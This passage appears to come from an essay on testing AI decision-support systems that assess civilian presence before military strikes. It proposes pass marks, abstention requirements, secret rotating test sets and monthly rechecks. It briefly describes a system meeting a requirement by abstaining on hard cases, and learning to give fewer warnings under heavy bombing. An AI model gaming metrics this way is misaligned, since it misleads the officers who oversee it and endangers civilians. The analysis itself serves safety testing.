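A system can meet a poorly designed requirement without being useful. If its answers only have to be right 95% of the time, it can answer a few easy cases and abstain on the rest. A system that only has to miss few civilian sites can warn about everything, and officers will learn to ignore it. Testers therefore need to measure how often the system gives an informative answer when the evidence is good enough to support one.

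Commercial and military pressure is more likely to lead to too few warnings than too many. Each warning takes time to check, so a programme judged by its speed has a reason to raise the cut-off for issuing warnings until the delays stop. This can happen unintentionally if developers label each warning that officers dismiss as a false alarm and retrain the system on those labels. Officers dismiss more warnings when they are busy, whether or not the warnings are true. The system would then learn to give fewer warnings during the heaviest bombing, when people have the least time to notice mistakes themselves. Developers should count only a later check of the site as evidence that a warning was false.

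Making a strike display overstate the chance that civilians are present would probably be a mistake, though some developers may want to do this to build in caution. Tan and colleagues show that this kind of bias is possible, since some reward schemes penalise overconfidence more than underconfidence and tend to produce less confident models. But officers who found out that "40%" usually meant 20% would start to discount every figure, including the accurate ones. It is safer to keep the probability accurate and put the caution into the rules for acting on it, such as a low cut-off for warnings or a high penalty for wrongly classifying a target as military.

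### A proposed acceptance test

Simmons-Edler and colleagues write that current certification procedures come from conventional weapons and offer little clarity on measures for AI. The table lists proposed requirements that a force could set before using a decision-support system to assess target status or civilian presence. The pass marks are illustrative and do not come from any law or existing standard.

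| What testers measure | Proposed pass mark | Failure it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Low scores for civilian presence, on at least 300 buildings that scored 10% or less | Civilians are present no more than 3 percentage points more often than the average score | Understated risk where strikes are most likely |
| Protected sites of known use, half of them with an outdated military record | The system calls no more than 8 of 300 "military" without a warning | Another Minab |
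| Upper end of the range for civilian numbers | The true number is higher in no more than 10% of cases | Surprise crowds, such as displaced families |
| Files from which testers have removed or aged one important item | The system names the gap in at least 95%, and its confidence falls | Missing data that looks like good news |
| Abstention | It abstains on at least 90% of files without decisive evidence, and answers at least 70% of files with it | Bluffing, and hedging on everything |
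| Suggested next check | It reduces the Brier score more than the quickest available check does | Token checks that settle nothing |
| Trained officers using the system at the pace planned for operations | They approve fewer mistaken targets than similar officers without it | Good software that people can't use well |

A system with a true miss rate of 5% would stay within the allowance of 8 misses in 300 less than one time in 20, so a pass gives reasonable assurance that the true rate is lower. A test with only 20 sites could not give that assurance even if the system missed none, because a system with a 5% miss rate would get all 20 right more than a third of the time.

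The system would have to meet every mark separately in each region where the force plans to use it, because an average across regions could hide one where it fails. The test cases would have to date from after the system's training ended. Testers should work outside the programme that is buying the system. They should keep the test cases secret and replace them after each attempt so that developers can't tune the system to them.

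The last row of the table should decide the outcome if the others conflict. A system could pass every technical test and still fail because officers working at the planned pace have no time to read its warnings. The force would then have to slow down or assign more staff, and test again. It should also retest if a commander later doubles the number of targets per day, because the original result no longer describes how people use the system.

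A system's pass should also be temporary. The force could check a random sample of proposed sites each month and repeat the full test after any major software update, mass displacement of civilians or move to a new region. If the system falls below the pass marks on a monthly sample, it should show "unknown" instead of scores for the affected kind of site until it passes again. Commanders would still have to verify those sites by other means, so the force would need to reduce the number of attacks to what its analysts can check.
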